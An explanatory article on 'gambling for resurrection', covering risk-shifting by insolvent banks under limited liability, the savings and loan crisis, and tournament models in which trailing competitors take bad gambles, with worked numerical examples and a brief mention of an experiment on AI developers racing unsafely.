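# Gambling for resurrection: when losing competitors take reckless risks

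## What gambling for resurrection means

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risk with poor average returns because you will lose unless you get lucky. The phrase comes from banking. When a bank's debts exceed its assets, its owners' stake is worth nothing, so they can benefit from a risky investment even if it will probably add to the bank's losses. They keep any surplus if the investment saves the bank, while others bear the loss if it fails. Economists used the idea to explain the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and other writers have since applied it to contestants, wartime leaders and AI developers.

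### Where the phrase comes from

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for long periods, mostly as mortgages. The surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. In 1981, according to Romer and Weingast's *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (1991), 85% of the roughly 3,750 thrifts with federal deposit insurance were losing money. Regulators merged or liquidated only some of the worst cases and let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Late in 1982 Congress passed the Garn-St Germain Act, which let thrifts hold a wider range of assets and relaxed their accounting rules. An insolvent thrift could therefore keep collecting government-guaranteed deposits and had more ways to invest them.

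The economist Edward Kane supplied the name "zombie" for such institutions. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, blamed Congress and the thrifts' insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), for splitting the industry "into the living and the living dead". A zombie bank, as the term came to be used, is one whose debts exceed the true value of its assets but which the authorities allow to stay open. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, defined economic insolvency by market values. Accountants, however, often record assets at the price the bank paid for them, and regulators have even more discretion, so a bank can be insolvent in Kane's sense for years before anyone declares it insolvent. In the same paper, Kane wrote of officials who tolerate "endgame gambles by failing clients".

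By 1991, "gambling for resurrection" was already an existing label when Romer and Weingast used it. They thought such gambling might well account for most of the explosive growth of the thrift problem. The General Accounting Office put the final cost of that problem at $160.1 billion, according to a history by the FDIC, the federal insurer of bank deposits. Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) lists other names then in use, including "heads I win, tails I break even" and "fourth-quarter football", which refers to a team that starts throwing long passes because it is behind late in the game. However, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that failing banks do not, on average, behave this way.

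### A bank with 95 in assets and 100 in debts

The incentive starts from limited liability, a rule or fact that caps what an actor can lose and leaves others to bear any further loss. Shareholders in a company can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot pursue them for the company's unpaid debts. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, a founding paper on conflicts between a firm's owners, managers and lenders, Jensen and Meckling (1976) wrote that limited liability does not remove the basic risk but "merely shifts it" to others.

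Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $100 million and holds assets worth $95 million. Ignoring interest and running costs, if the bank invests safely, its assets will still be worth $95 million when the debts fall due. The depositors will receive all of that, the deposit insurer will add the missing $5 million, and the owners will get nothing.

Now suppose the bank can exchange its assets for a gamble that pays 120 with probability 25% and 70 with probability 75%. The average payment is

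0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 70 = 82.5,

so the exchange destroys 12.5 of value. Somebody who owned all the assets and answered for all the debts would turn it down, unless the excitement was worth 12.5.

The bank's owners, however, do better with the gamble. If it succeeds, the bank pays its depositors 100 and the owners keep 20. If it fails, they get nothing, the same as on the safe course. The gamble is therefore worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 to them. The insurer pays nothing after a win and 30 after a loss, so its expected bill is 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, compared with a certain 5 on the safe course. The gamble leaves it 17.5 worse off on average, of which 5 goes to the owners and 12.5 is lost.

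Economists call this risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier course whose gains go to the chooser and whose losses fall on others. The owners may do this even if they are not reckless by temperament and know that the gamble will fail three times in four.

The bank doesn't have to be insolvent already, either. The gamble turns each unit of assets into about 1.263 units (120/95) if it succeeds and 0.737 units (70/95) if it fails, so we can apply it to banks that also owe 100 but have different amounts of assets.

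| Assets | Owners, safe course | Owners, gamble | Insurer's loss, safe course | Insurer's expected loss, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 105 | 5 | 8.2 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 120 | 20 | 12.9 | 0 | 8.7 |

The bank with 105 is solvent, since it could pay every depositor today and leave its owners with 5. The owners would still prefer the gamble, because it gives them a quarter of a chance at 32.6, worth 8.2 on average. If a bank near this size has assets of A, the safe course gives its owners A − 100 and the gamble gives them 0.25 × (1.263A − 100) on average. The two are equal when A is about 109.6. The owners prefer the gamble until assets reach that figure, after which they have too much of their own money at stake.

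The owners of the bank with 105 have the same reason to gamble as the owners of the insolvent bank, although their bank is still solvent and so, strictly speaking, is not seeking resurrection. A supervisor who steps in only at insolvency will therefore do so after that reason has appeared.

The gamble also stops appealing to owners when assets fall below about 79.2, because even a win then leaves the bank with less than 100. The owners of a bank with 75 get nothing whether or not it takes this gamble, but a riskier one might attract them. Suppose they could exchange the 75 for a one-in-ten chance of 150, with 40 otherwise. The average falls to 51, the owners' stake becomes worth 5, and the insurer's expected loss rises from 25 to 54. This is a terrible investment by ordinary standards, but the owners gain as much from it as the owners of the healthier bank gained from the milder gamble.

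### Convex payoffs and the value of spread

A graph of what the owners receive against the assets' final value is flat at zero until assets reach 100, then rises one for one. This payoff is convex, meaning it rises more with good outcomes than it falls with bad ones. The owners therefore benefit from spread itself, which is how widely the possible outcomes of a choice vary around their average.

The effect is easiest to see in bets with fair odds, which don't change the average. If the bank with 95 takes an even chance of 115 or 75, the average is still 95, but the owners now have an even chance of 15, worth 7.5. If the bet widens to 125 or 65, their stake is worth 12.5. The insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 12.5 and then to 17.5, matching the owners' gains, so these bets only move wealth from the insurer to the owners. The original gamble also destroyed some wealth, because its average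 was lower, and the owners accepted the lower average to get the spread.

In finance, such a stake is usually described as a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a set date. The holder profits if the thing is worth more than that price on the date, and otherwise lets the option lapse. Jensen and Meckling describe shareholders in a firm with debts as holding the right to buy the firm back from its lenders by paying what it owes. In the example, that price is 100. If the assets are worth 120, the owners pay the 100 and are 20 better off, and if the assets are worth 70, they leave the firm to its lenders.

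The option account goes back to work by Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton in the early 1970s. Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) applied it to corporate debt. In an interview for CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), he spoke of an "isomorphism between leveraged equity and a call option", where leveraged equity is the owners' stake in a firm that has borrowed. The option account is more general than the bank example. An option becomes more valuable as the price of the underlying asset becomes more variable, because its holder benefits from the rises and can ignore the falls. This holds for many distributions of outcomes besides two-way bets with convenient numbers.

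Jensen and Meckling used the result to show how owners might exploit a lender. Their firm can choose between two projects that cost the same and have the same total value but differ in variance. An owner who promises the steadier project, sells bonds on the strength of that promise and then switches to the riskier one has taken wealth from the bondholders. They then let the riskier project be worse on average as well. In words, their equation is

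gain to owners = loss to lenders − fall in the value of the firm.

With the bank's figures, and the insurer in place of the lenders, the equation is 5 = 17.5 − 12.5. The owners gain whenever the transfer is larger than the waste. The equation does not depend on the option formula, which Jensen and Meckling used only for intuition, noting that it does not strictly apply once the owners' incentives change the value of the firm.

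### Why lenders do not simply refuse

Lenders can work this out too. Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has put $10,000. They compared such an entrepreneur to someone playing poker on borrowed money who can lose only a very small stake of their own.

Suppose our bank had no insurance and had not yet raised its money. Lenders who expected the safe course would pay 95 for its promise of 100. Lenders who expected the gamble would pay only 77.5, since they would collect 100 a quarter of the time and 70 otherwise. When lenders anticipate the gamble, the owners therefore bear its cost, and they would do better to bind themselves in advance by accepting audits and restrictions on what the firm may do. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such restrictions could be complete, since they would have to cover most of how the business is run.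 Restrictions also come too late for debts that a firm took on while it was sound and nobody was worried.

Deposit insurance weakens even this protection. In *On Risk, Leverage and Banks*, Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012) describe limited liability as a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. Owners whose assets are worth 70 can in effect hand them over in full settlement of a debt of 100. For the bank that took the gamble, average assets less debts are 82.5 − 100 = −17.5, and the put is worth 22.5. Together they make 5, the same figure as before. When deposits are insured, the insurer has in effect granted the option, so the put's value is also the insurer's expected loss. Ordinary lenders would charge for the option, but Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen point out that when taxpayers guarantee the debt, the price of borrowing may not reflect it at all.

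In the 1980s, American deposit insurance let insured institutions fund risky assets at roughly the interest rate the Treasury paid, for a basic premium of one-twelfth of one percent of deposits a year (Kane, 1987, *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*). The guarantee gave depositors little reason to ask what an institution did with their money. Akerlof and Romer argue that private lenders will stop lending on terms that let borrowers exploit them, but a government can continue because it has the power to tax.

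### Losing, shielded from loss, and able to gamble

The bank's owners will want the original gamble only if the bank is losing or close to it, their losses are capped, and they have a riskier option available.

Suppose first that losses are not capped, so the owners of the bank with 95 must repay the whole debt, and that they are rich enough to do so. They would lose 5 by playing it safe, while the gamble would gain them 20 a quarter of the time and lose them 30 otherwise, an average loss of 17.5. They are still losing and could still gamble, but they have no reason to.

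Owners with full liability may still take long shots. Suppose the same owners are offered a one-in-twenty chance that the assets will be worth 190, with 90 otherwise. The average is 0.05 × 190 + 0.95 × 90 = 95, so the odds are fair, and the owners lose 5 on average, as they would on the safe course. They may take the bet in desperation or decline it out of caution, but no one else pays for it either way, so it is not gambling for resurrection in the sense that worried the economists. If the owners' liability is capped again, the same bet is worth 4.5 to them, all of it at the insurer's expense. A long shot by a losing actor is therefore poor evidence of the problem unless one knows the odds and who would have paid for failure.

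To restore some of the missing liability, Kane suggested making the shareholders of insured institutions liable for losses up to a multiple of the face value of their shares, with assets held in escrow so that they could not avoid paying. Judging by the example, a small extension might achieve little. If the owners must cover the first 10 of any shortfall, the safe course costs them 5 and the gamble costs them 2.5 on average, so they still gamble. The safe course becomes better for them only when their liability exceeds about 13.3.

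Even with their losses capped, the owners of the healthy bank with 120 turn the original gamble down, because it would exchange a certain 20 for 12.9. But they may still shift risk to the insurer. An even chance of 150 or 90 has fair odds, yet it is worth 25 to them because the insurer covers the 10 that is missing after a bad outcome. Limited liability can therefore make a fair bet attractive to the owners of a sound bank, but they will accept a bad one like the original gamble only if the bank's margin is thin or negative.

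These calculations assume that owners care only about averages. Most people also dislike risk, but the threshold remains when that is taken into account. *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a paper for a May 1996 conference, examines how much a risk-averse firm invests in a risky project. With limited liability, the firm always invests more than it would under full liability. When its value falls below a certain positive level, it invests as much as it can, which the paper calls a bet for resurrection.

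The examples assume that a gamble is available, but real owners can take only the gambles that the law, their lenders and the market allow. The Garn-St Germain Act gave thrifts more options. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Gambling for redemption or ripoff* describes how owners can also gamble because of the law on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The other parties to these contracts can claim pledged assets without waiting for the bankruptcy process. They will therefore deal even with a shaky firm, which lets its owners gamble with the firm's assets.

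Sometimes the gamble is simply to carry on, which an outsider looking for bold new investments would miss. In *Pricing the Gamble for Resurrection and the Consequences of Renegotiation and Debt Design*, Decamps and Faure-Grimaud study owners who must decide, just before a repayment is due, whether to shut the firm or keep it running. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen cite the argument that banks gambled after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 by holding on to risky assets when selling them might have saved the bank.

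### Two neighbouring ideas

Akerlof and Romer thought that gambling explained too little of what happened at the thrifts. A person who hopes that a risky loan will pay off still checks the borrower's application, and many thrifts did not. Akerlof and Romer proposed looting instead, in which owners who can take out more than the firm's true value do so, then let it fail and leave the debts behind. If the owners of the bank with 95 could pay themselves 10, they would have a certain 10 in place of a gamble worth 5, and the insurer would have to pay 15. Looting exploits the same cap on losses, but looters don't hope for the firm to recover and gain nothing from a wider spread of outcomes.

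Another related explanation, from psychology, is that people who have already lost money may take risks to get back to where they started. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen connect this tendency with loss aversion, the finding that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains. On this account past losses should drive the gambling, whereas on the option account the cause is how little the owners now have at stake, however they got there. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen concede that the two explanations are impossible to separate when past losses are the reason the owners have little at stake, as they often are.

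In a bank, it is also hard to separate being behind from being shielded from losses, because both depend on the gap between the bank's assets and its debts. In other settings, the two can occur separately. A company may trail its rivals badly and still have to pay for every loss it causes. A contest that rewards only the winner can also give those behind a convex payoff with no lender or insurer involved.

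## The case that losing actors gamble

A losing actor may take a bad gamble for either of two reasons. Its losses may be capped, as limited liability caps those of the bank's owners. Or the prize may go only to the winner, so that a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one.

### A floor under losses

Even a risk-averse firm with limited liability takes as much risk as it can once its value is low enough. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet derived this threshold in *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability* for a decision-maker who is guaranteed a minimum level of wealth and chooses how much risk to take, up to some maximum.

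A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Economists represent dislike of risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth and rises more slowly as wealth grows. If utility is the square root of wealth, a wealth of 100 has a utility of 10, and a wealth of 400 has a utility of 20. Suppose an owner can stake any amount up to 30 on a fair coin toss, and her wealth cannot fall below zero even if she loses more than she has.

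If she starts with 20 and stays out, her utility is √20 = 4.47. If she stakes the full 30, she ends with 50 or with nothing, which is worth ½ × √50 = 3.54 on average, so she stays out. If she starts with 5, staying out is worth √5 = 2.24 and staking 30 is worth ½ × √35 = 2.96, so she stakes six times what she owns. The threshold in this example is a wealth of 10, where the two choices are equally good.

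The owner's best choice is either to stake nothing or to stake the maximum, and it switches from one to the other at the threshold. If she has 5 and stakes 3, she can lose all 3, and because she is risk-averse, she would rather not take that bet. Once the stake exceeds 5, raising it increases her possible winnings but not her possible loss. With full liability, her risk aversion would lead her to refuse every fair bet at any level of wealth.

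She may accept terrible odds too. If she wins only one time in four, a stake of 30 loses 15 on average, ignoring the floor. She still takes the bet if she starts with less than 2, the wealth at which she is indifferent (¼ × √32 = √2 ≈ 1.41). Worse odds lower this threshold but don't eliminate it. A larger maximum stake raises it. If she could stake 300 on the fair toss, she would gamble with any wealth below 100. A rule that limits the size of the gamble can therefore keep moderately weak firms cautious even if it leaves their liability unchanged.

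The result holds only if the owner cares just about her final wealth, faces no further penalty for losses below the floor, and finds the floor bearable. If her utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, as logarithmic utility does, she would not risk ending with nothing.

Gollier and colleagues also warned that fresh equity does not necessarily reduce the risk the owner wants to take, unless her risk aversion meets a further condition. In the later paper, *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, they let the firm choose among several risky assets and found that limited liability can lead it to concentrate on inefficient ones, meaning assets that offer a worse combination of average return and variance than some other available portfolio.

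In this theory, people know the odds and respond to them. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2019), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, found experimentally that limited liability increased investment. They attributed more than a third of the increase to motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because it suits them. Protection from losses thus seems to make people more optimistic, which is a further reason to expect gambles, separate from the one in the theory.

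### A prize only for the winner

A contest can produce the same behaviour without any floor. Economists call a contest a tournament if the reward depends on rank rather than absolute performance. Suppose two contestants are entering the last stage of a tournament with a single prize. One is ahead, and luck will raise or lower each score before the end.

If luck follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, so does the final difference between the scores. The average of that difference is the gap, and its standard deviation is the spread. The laggard wins if luck more than makes up the gap:

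laggard's chance of winning = Φ(−gap / spread),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a gap of 1 and a spread of 1, the laggard wins 15.9% of the time. If the laggard can raise the spread to 2, its chance rises to 30.9%, and the leader's falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. A spread of 4 would give the laggard 40.1%, and a spread of 10 would give it 46.0%.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, point out that taking more risk can never raise the laggard's chance of winning above one half. With enormous risk, the gap stops mattering and the contest becomes a coin toss, which is still far better for the laggard than one chance in six.

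The laggard will also accept a lower average score in return for more spread. Suppose the risky course doubles the spread from 1 to 2 but lowers the laggard's average score by half a unit, widening the gap from 1 to 1.5. Its chance of winning is then Φ(−0.75) = 22.7%, up from 15.9%. Only the ratio of gap to spread matters, so doubling the spread helps the laggard as long as the gap less than doubles. A contestant that trails by 1 would therefore sacrifice up to 1 unit of average score, and one that trails by 3 would sacrifice up to 3, while one that is level would sacrifice nothing. This is gambling for resurrection, and it lowers the leader's chance of winning the prize.

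The leader has the opposite incentive. Chen and colleagues proved that in a two-player tournament with a limit on risk, the leader takes no risk at all, which they call locking in, while the laggard takes as much as the limit allows. This holds for any symmetric, continuous distribution of luck with a single peak, not just the normal distribution. They credit Bronars (1987) with first noting the opposed incentives. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, extended the advice to other kinds of weakness, such as low average ability or a handicap. They also found cases in which a contestant that is neither strong nor weak does best with an intermediate amount of risk.

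Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) makes the boldest version of the claim. In its model, two agents pay a running cost for as long as they stay in a contest. Each can advance safely at a fixed rate or make a risky move whose progress is uncertain, and in the basic version only the agent in front can win the prize at any given moment. Liu found that a follower who stays in always takes the risky move, however low its average return.

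He reasons that if the follower plays safe, the leader can play safe too, so the gap never changes and the leader is certain to win. The follower would then be spending resources on a contest it is certain to lose, and would do better to quit. The leader stays safe whenever the risky move has the lower average return.

Liu's own results qualify "however low." The follower drops out once the gap reaches a certain size. That size shrinks as the risky move's average return falls, and it approaches zero as the return falls without limit, so very bad gambles attract only followers who are close behind. In *Hail Mary Pass*, if the risky move is somewhat better on average than the safe one, a leader with a large lead also takes it to push a struggling follower out. If the move is much better, both agents take it throughout.

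In the two-firm model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the firm that is behind is more likely than the leader to choose a risky line of research over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

### Contests with many rivals

In a larger field, a contestant can have reason to take risks without trailing anybody. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, when a fixed proportion of contestants win, a contestant should choose the riskier performance if that proportion is less than half and the safer one if it is more than half.

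If the top tenth win in a large field of equally able contestants, the winning score is about 1.28 standard deviations above average. A contestant who doubles the spread of their own score, while everyone else's stays the same, raises their chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If the top nine-tenths win, the same change lowers it from 90% to 74%. More spread helps when prizes are few because the typical contestant starts out behind the score needed to win.

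Chen and colleagues concluded that in tournaments with three or more players and one prize, every player takes the maximum risk from the start. In the last stage, the leader plays safe only if its lead is large enough, and everyone else keeps taking the maximum risk. The lead it needs grows with the number of rivals, because one of them is more likely to get lucky.

In a crowded contest of this kind, the laggards were already taking all the risk they could, so falling behind does not make them bolder. They take more risk than the leader because the leader has become cautious. A test of the view therefore needs more than a comparison of leaders with laggards at one moment, which cannot show whether the laggards have started to gamble or the leader has stopped.

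### Why the laggard differs and the leader copies

Both contestants care about the spread of the difference between their scores, and this depends on how closely their luck moves together. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, then

spread = √(2 − 2ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 1, and a laggard that trails by 1 has a 15.9% chance of winning. If the two make exactly opposite bets, the correlation is −1, the spread is 2, and the laggard's chance rises to 30.9%, although neither score varies more than before. If they make the same bet, the correlation is 1 and the spread is zero, so the leader is certain to win. A laggard can therefore gamble by doing something different from the leader, which an observer who measured only the risk of each course on its own would miss.

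Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, built a model of research races on the same idea. Two firms with fixed budgets choose between two lines of research in each period. Their results are independent unless they choose the same line, in which case they succeed or fail together, like two laboratories testing the same ceramic for use in a superconductor.

Suppose the better line succeeds 50% of the time, the worse line succeeds 40% of the time, and the laggard is one step behind. If both firms take the better line, the gap cannot change. If the laggard takes the worse line while the leader takes the better one, the laggard draws level with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and the leader moves another step ahead with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The laggard loses ground on average, but it now has a chance of catching up.

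A leader that expected this would also switch to the worse line to match its rival, and the laggard would then want to switch back. This is like the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In Cabral's equilibrium, both firms choose at random. When the two lines are almost equally promising and the lead is large, the leader takes the better line more than half of the time and the laggard less than half, so the gap tends to grow. If one line is much better, both firms take it, so there is a limit to what a laggard will sacrifice to be different.

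Cabral explained the leader's caution by saying that for the leader "things can only get worse". The leader has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead, while the laggard has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind. The same reasoning applies when actors choose how much risk to take instead of which line to follow. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral presented this as a formal version of the sporting idea that the laggard has nothing to lose.

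Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied two players whose choices change the variance of their relative position but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. In an earlier version, Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, each player's payoff rises with its position but stays within fixed bounds, so a player far ahead has little left to gain and one far behind has little left to lose. Anderson and Cabral also found a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

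Leaders may not always play safe, because they can sometimes copy a laggard's gamble. If both contestants' risky options pay off together, a leader that expects the laggard to gamble can do the same and keep its lead. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, allowed for every degree of correlation between the risky options and found that risk-taking depends crucially on that correlation as well as on the size of the lead. This may help to explain why, in a two-fund model by Taylor (2003) described by Chen and colleagues, the better-performing fund takes more systematic risk, meaning risk from the market as a whole.

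Copying also depends on the leader having only one rival. Cabral contrasts a two-boat sailing race, in which the leader covers the other boat by staying with it, with a race among many boats, in which the best strategy is much more complicated. He suspects the same is true of research. A laggard with many rivals may therefore find it easier to pursue a different strategy from the leader's.

### Being behind and being shielded from loss

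In these contest models, an actor who takes the risky course can lose only ground in the contest, because the models leave out accidents that somebody has to pay for. Adding such an accident lets us see how the prize and the floor interact.

Suppose the two contestants with a gap of 1 compete for a prize of 100. Either can double the spread from 1 to 2, but doing so adds a 5% chance of losing 1,000, whoever wins. Doubling the spread shifts about 15 percentage points of winning chance from the leader to the laggard, which raises the laggard's expected winnings by about 15 and lowers the leader's by the same amount. The added risk carries an expected loss of 50 for an actor with full liability, but only 5 for one whose liability is capped at 100.

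| | Pays the full loss of 1,000 | Pays no more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard | Gains 15, pays 50: refuses | Gains 15, pays 5: accepts |
| Leader | Loses 15, pays 50: refuses | Loses 15, pays 5: refuses |

Only the laggard with capped losses gambles. The fully liable laggard is just as far behind and has just as much to gain, but it would lose too much in the accident. The leader with capped losses could also pass most of the damage to others, but it declines because gambling makes it more likely to lose the prize. When the laggard with capped losses gambles, it gains 10 on average, the leader loses 15, and outsiders lose 45. Their combined loss is 50, which equals the expected damage from the accident.

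The laggard accepts the gamble if its liability is capped below about 300. With full liability, it accepts once the prize exceeds about 333, since 15% of that is 50. So when the prize is large enough, a laggard gambles even without a shield. The shielded leader refuses this gamble whatever the prize, because gambling only lowers its chance of winning.

The gap between the contestants also matters. With the original prize, the shielded laggard gambles when it trails by between about 0.26 and 3.3. At smaller gaps, the extra spread adds too little to a chance of winning that is already good. At larger gaps, it has almost no chance even with double the spread. A gamble with an even wider spread might still attract it, just as a long shot could attract the owners of the most insolvent bank.

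In practice, the two conditions can be hard to separate. A firm with only 100 in assets cannot pay 1,000, whatever the law requires, so having few assets also limits its losses. If falling behind drains the firm's funds, it gradually reduces how much the firm can still lose.

### What the gamble and the payoff must be like

The prize mechanism applies only when a gamble widens the spread of the contestants' relative results. In the experimental AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. But an unsafe choice can help a contestant without widening that spread. If cutting safety simply makes a developer faster, it improves the developer's average result, so the leader can benefit from it too.

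In the tournament with a gap of 1 and a spread of 1, half a unit of extra speed would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 15.9% to 30.9%, just as doubling the spread did. The same extra speed would raise the leader's chance from 84.1% to 93.3%. An observer who saw only the laggard's choice could not tell whether the laggard wanted the extra speed or the wider spread.

A gamble also fails to widen the spread if the leader can copy it, so secrecy can matter. Cabral assumed that the firms choose at the same time and conjectured that a leader that could see its rival's choice first would gain a further advantage.

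The view also assumes that an actor's payoff depends little on how badly it loses. If contestants were paid in proportion to their scores, extra spread would not raise their average pay, and a risk-averse laggard would avoid it. Suppose instead that the laggard in the tournament wins 100 if it comes first and otherwise pays a penalty for each unit by which it loses. Doubling the spread raises its average shortfall from 1.08 to 1.40 units, counting a win as a shortfall of zero. The penalty must reach about 48 a unit, nearly half the prize, before the laggard prefers to play safe.

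The floor is easier to undermine, at least in the square-root example. If the owner with 5 stakes 30 and loses, she leaves 25 unpaid. That debt may still hurt her, through shame or because creditors pursue her later income. She will refuse the gamble if each unpaid unit hurts about a quarter as much as losing a unit of her own money would at her present wealth.

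## The case that actors in trouble turn cautious or give up

Critics of the case for gambling argue that the owners of an insolvent bank may still have something to lose, and that a trailing contestant may quit. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, collect several reasons why a troubled bank might avoid risk. Its owners may have profitable years ahead, its managers want to keep their jobs, and its creditors and supervisors can restrict what it does. Organisational researchers add that people under threat often fall back on what they already know, and economists who study research races argue that competitors far behind tend to stop trying.

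### Future profits

Charter value, or franchise value, is the economists' term for the value of what a bank's licence and loyal customers will earn in later years. It does not appear on the balance sheet, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. In *Franchise Value and Risk-Taking in Modern Banks*, Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014) set out the usual argument that the more the shareholders' stake is worth, the more of any loss they bear themselves. In a model by Suarez (1994), described by Ben-David and colleagues, a bank with market power expects high future profits and takes less risk to protect them.

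The argument is easy to test on the bank that owes 100, whose gamble multiplies its assets by about 1.263 a quarter of the time and by about 0.737 otherwise. Suppose the bank also has future profits worth 10, which its owners keep only if it can pay its debts. With assets of 105, the two courses are worth

safe course = (105 − 100) + 10 = 15,

gamble = 0.25 × (132.6 − 100 + 10) ≈ 10.7.

| Assets | Future profits | Owners, safe course | Owners, gamble | Owners' choice |
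|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | 5 | 8.2 | Gamble |
| 105 | 10 | 15 | 10.7 | Safe course |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Gamble |
| 95 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | Gamble |

The owners of the bank with 105 now refuse a gamble they would otherwise have taken, because playing safe keeps the future profits for certain and gambling would lose them three times in four. But the same profits make the gamble more attractive to the owners of the bank with 95. Their bank will fail if it plays safe, so they can keep the profits only by gambling and winning.

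Having something to lose therefore restrains only those who can still keep it by being careful. Without future profits, owners prefer this gamble when assets are below about 109.6. Future profits of 5 lower that threshold to about 104, and once they are worth about 8.8, every solvent bank turns the gamble down. For banks with assets below 100, larger future profits only increase what owners gain if the gamble succeeds.

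The owners of the bank with 95 could preserve its future profits by putting in the missing 5 themselves. They would then own a bank with assets of 100 and future profits worth 10, a net gain of 5, which is still less than the 7.5 they expect from the gamble. The rescue is better once future profits exceed about 13.3. Ben-David and colleagues credit Myers (1977) with the finding that shareholders of heavily indebted firms have little reason to raise new equity. In this example, the reason is that the owners' 5 covers a shortfall the insurer would otherwise have covered. Ben-David and colleagues add that a bank in distress is more likely to have poor future profits, so owners often have too little to gain from a rescue when the bank most needs one.

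Martynova and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which affects healthy banks too. A bank with a valuable franchise can borrow more and so gamble on a larger scale, whereas the bank in the example can gamble only with the assets it has.

Suppose a bank's safe core business costs 100, and the bank can borrow to buy a risky asset. For every 100 invested, the asset has a 90% chance of returning 110 and a 10% chance of returning nothing, so it returns 99 on average, a loss of 1. In the simplest version of the model, lenders charge no interest, but they stop lending when the managers would gain more by diverting the bank's assets than by running the bank. Suppose also that the managers can divert 12% of the assets.

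If the core business earns 13.5, the gamble pays only if the bank borrows more than 15, and lenders will not lend that much. If the core business earns 20, the bank needs to borrow more than about 22, and lenders will lend up to 200. If the bank borrows 200, the owners expect 0.9 × (20 + 20) = 36 from gambling, compared with 20 from playing safe. A more valuable core business raises the amount the bank must borrow before gambling pays, but it raises the amount lenders will lend by far more.

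Martynova and colleagues use this to explain why some firms with excellent businesses lost so much in 2008. The Swiss bank UBS earned a steady return of more than 30% on capital in its wealth management business, yet it built up a portfolio of credit derivatives in two years and lost over $50 billion. UBS was not gambling for resurrection. The case counts against the general claim that valuable future profits make a bank careful, though the claim can still hold where a supervisor limits borrowing.

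### Managers who have one job

Shareholders can spread their money across many firms, whereas a manager usually has one job and skills that may be worth less elsewhere. Chief executives often lose their jobs when a firm restructures its debts or files for bankruptcy. Ben-David and colleagues cite Rose-Ackerman (1991) for the conclusion that this gives managers reason to run the firm conservatively. A bank controlled by its managers could therefore be more cautious than its shareholders would like. They also cite Saunders, Stock and Travlos (1990), who found that American banks controlled by shareholders were riskier than those controlled by managers. That finding fits the argument, but it covers banks in general and is weak evidence of what managers do once failure is close.

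Close to failure, the manager's interest can reverse as the owners' did. At the bank with 105, a manager who owns no shares and cares only about keeping the job does better to play safe, because the safe course keeps the job for certain and the gamble keeps it one time in four. At the bank with 95, the same manager does better to gamble, because the safe course is certain to lose the job and the gamble still has a one-in-four chance of saving it. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that managers with no profitable projects may choose risky ones for some chance of keeping their position.

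But the manager would choose a different gamble from the owners. Without shares, the manager gains nothing from a surplus and so wants the bet most likely to bring assets up to 100. With assets of 95, a fair bet could pay exactly 100 with probability 95% and nothing with probability 5%. Owners with no future profits would gain nothing from this bet, but those with future profits of 10 would value it at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, more than they expect from the original gamble.

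An insolvent bank whose managers or owners have something to preserve may therefore look for a strategy that nearly always works but is ruinous when it fails. In most years, an observer would mistake this strategy for caution.

### Creditors and supervisors

Lenders and supervisors can stop a gamble that owners and managers both want. Lenders write covenants, which are loan conditions that limit what the borrower may do, and they can lend for short periods. Firms have a reason to accept these limits because borrowers with good reputations get better terms later.

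Ben-David and colleagues report mixed evidence from outside banking. Gilje (2017), who could observe the risk of individual projects directly, found that firms chose less risky projects as they approached distress, while another study they cite supports the view that distressed firms have reason to increase risk. Debts averaged 52% of assets in Gilje's sample, compared with over 90% at the banks Ben-David and colleagues studied. The owners of most of Gilje's firms may therefore have had much more of their own money at stake than the owners in our example.

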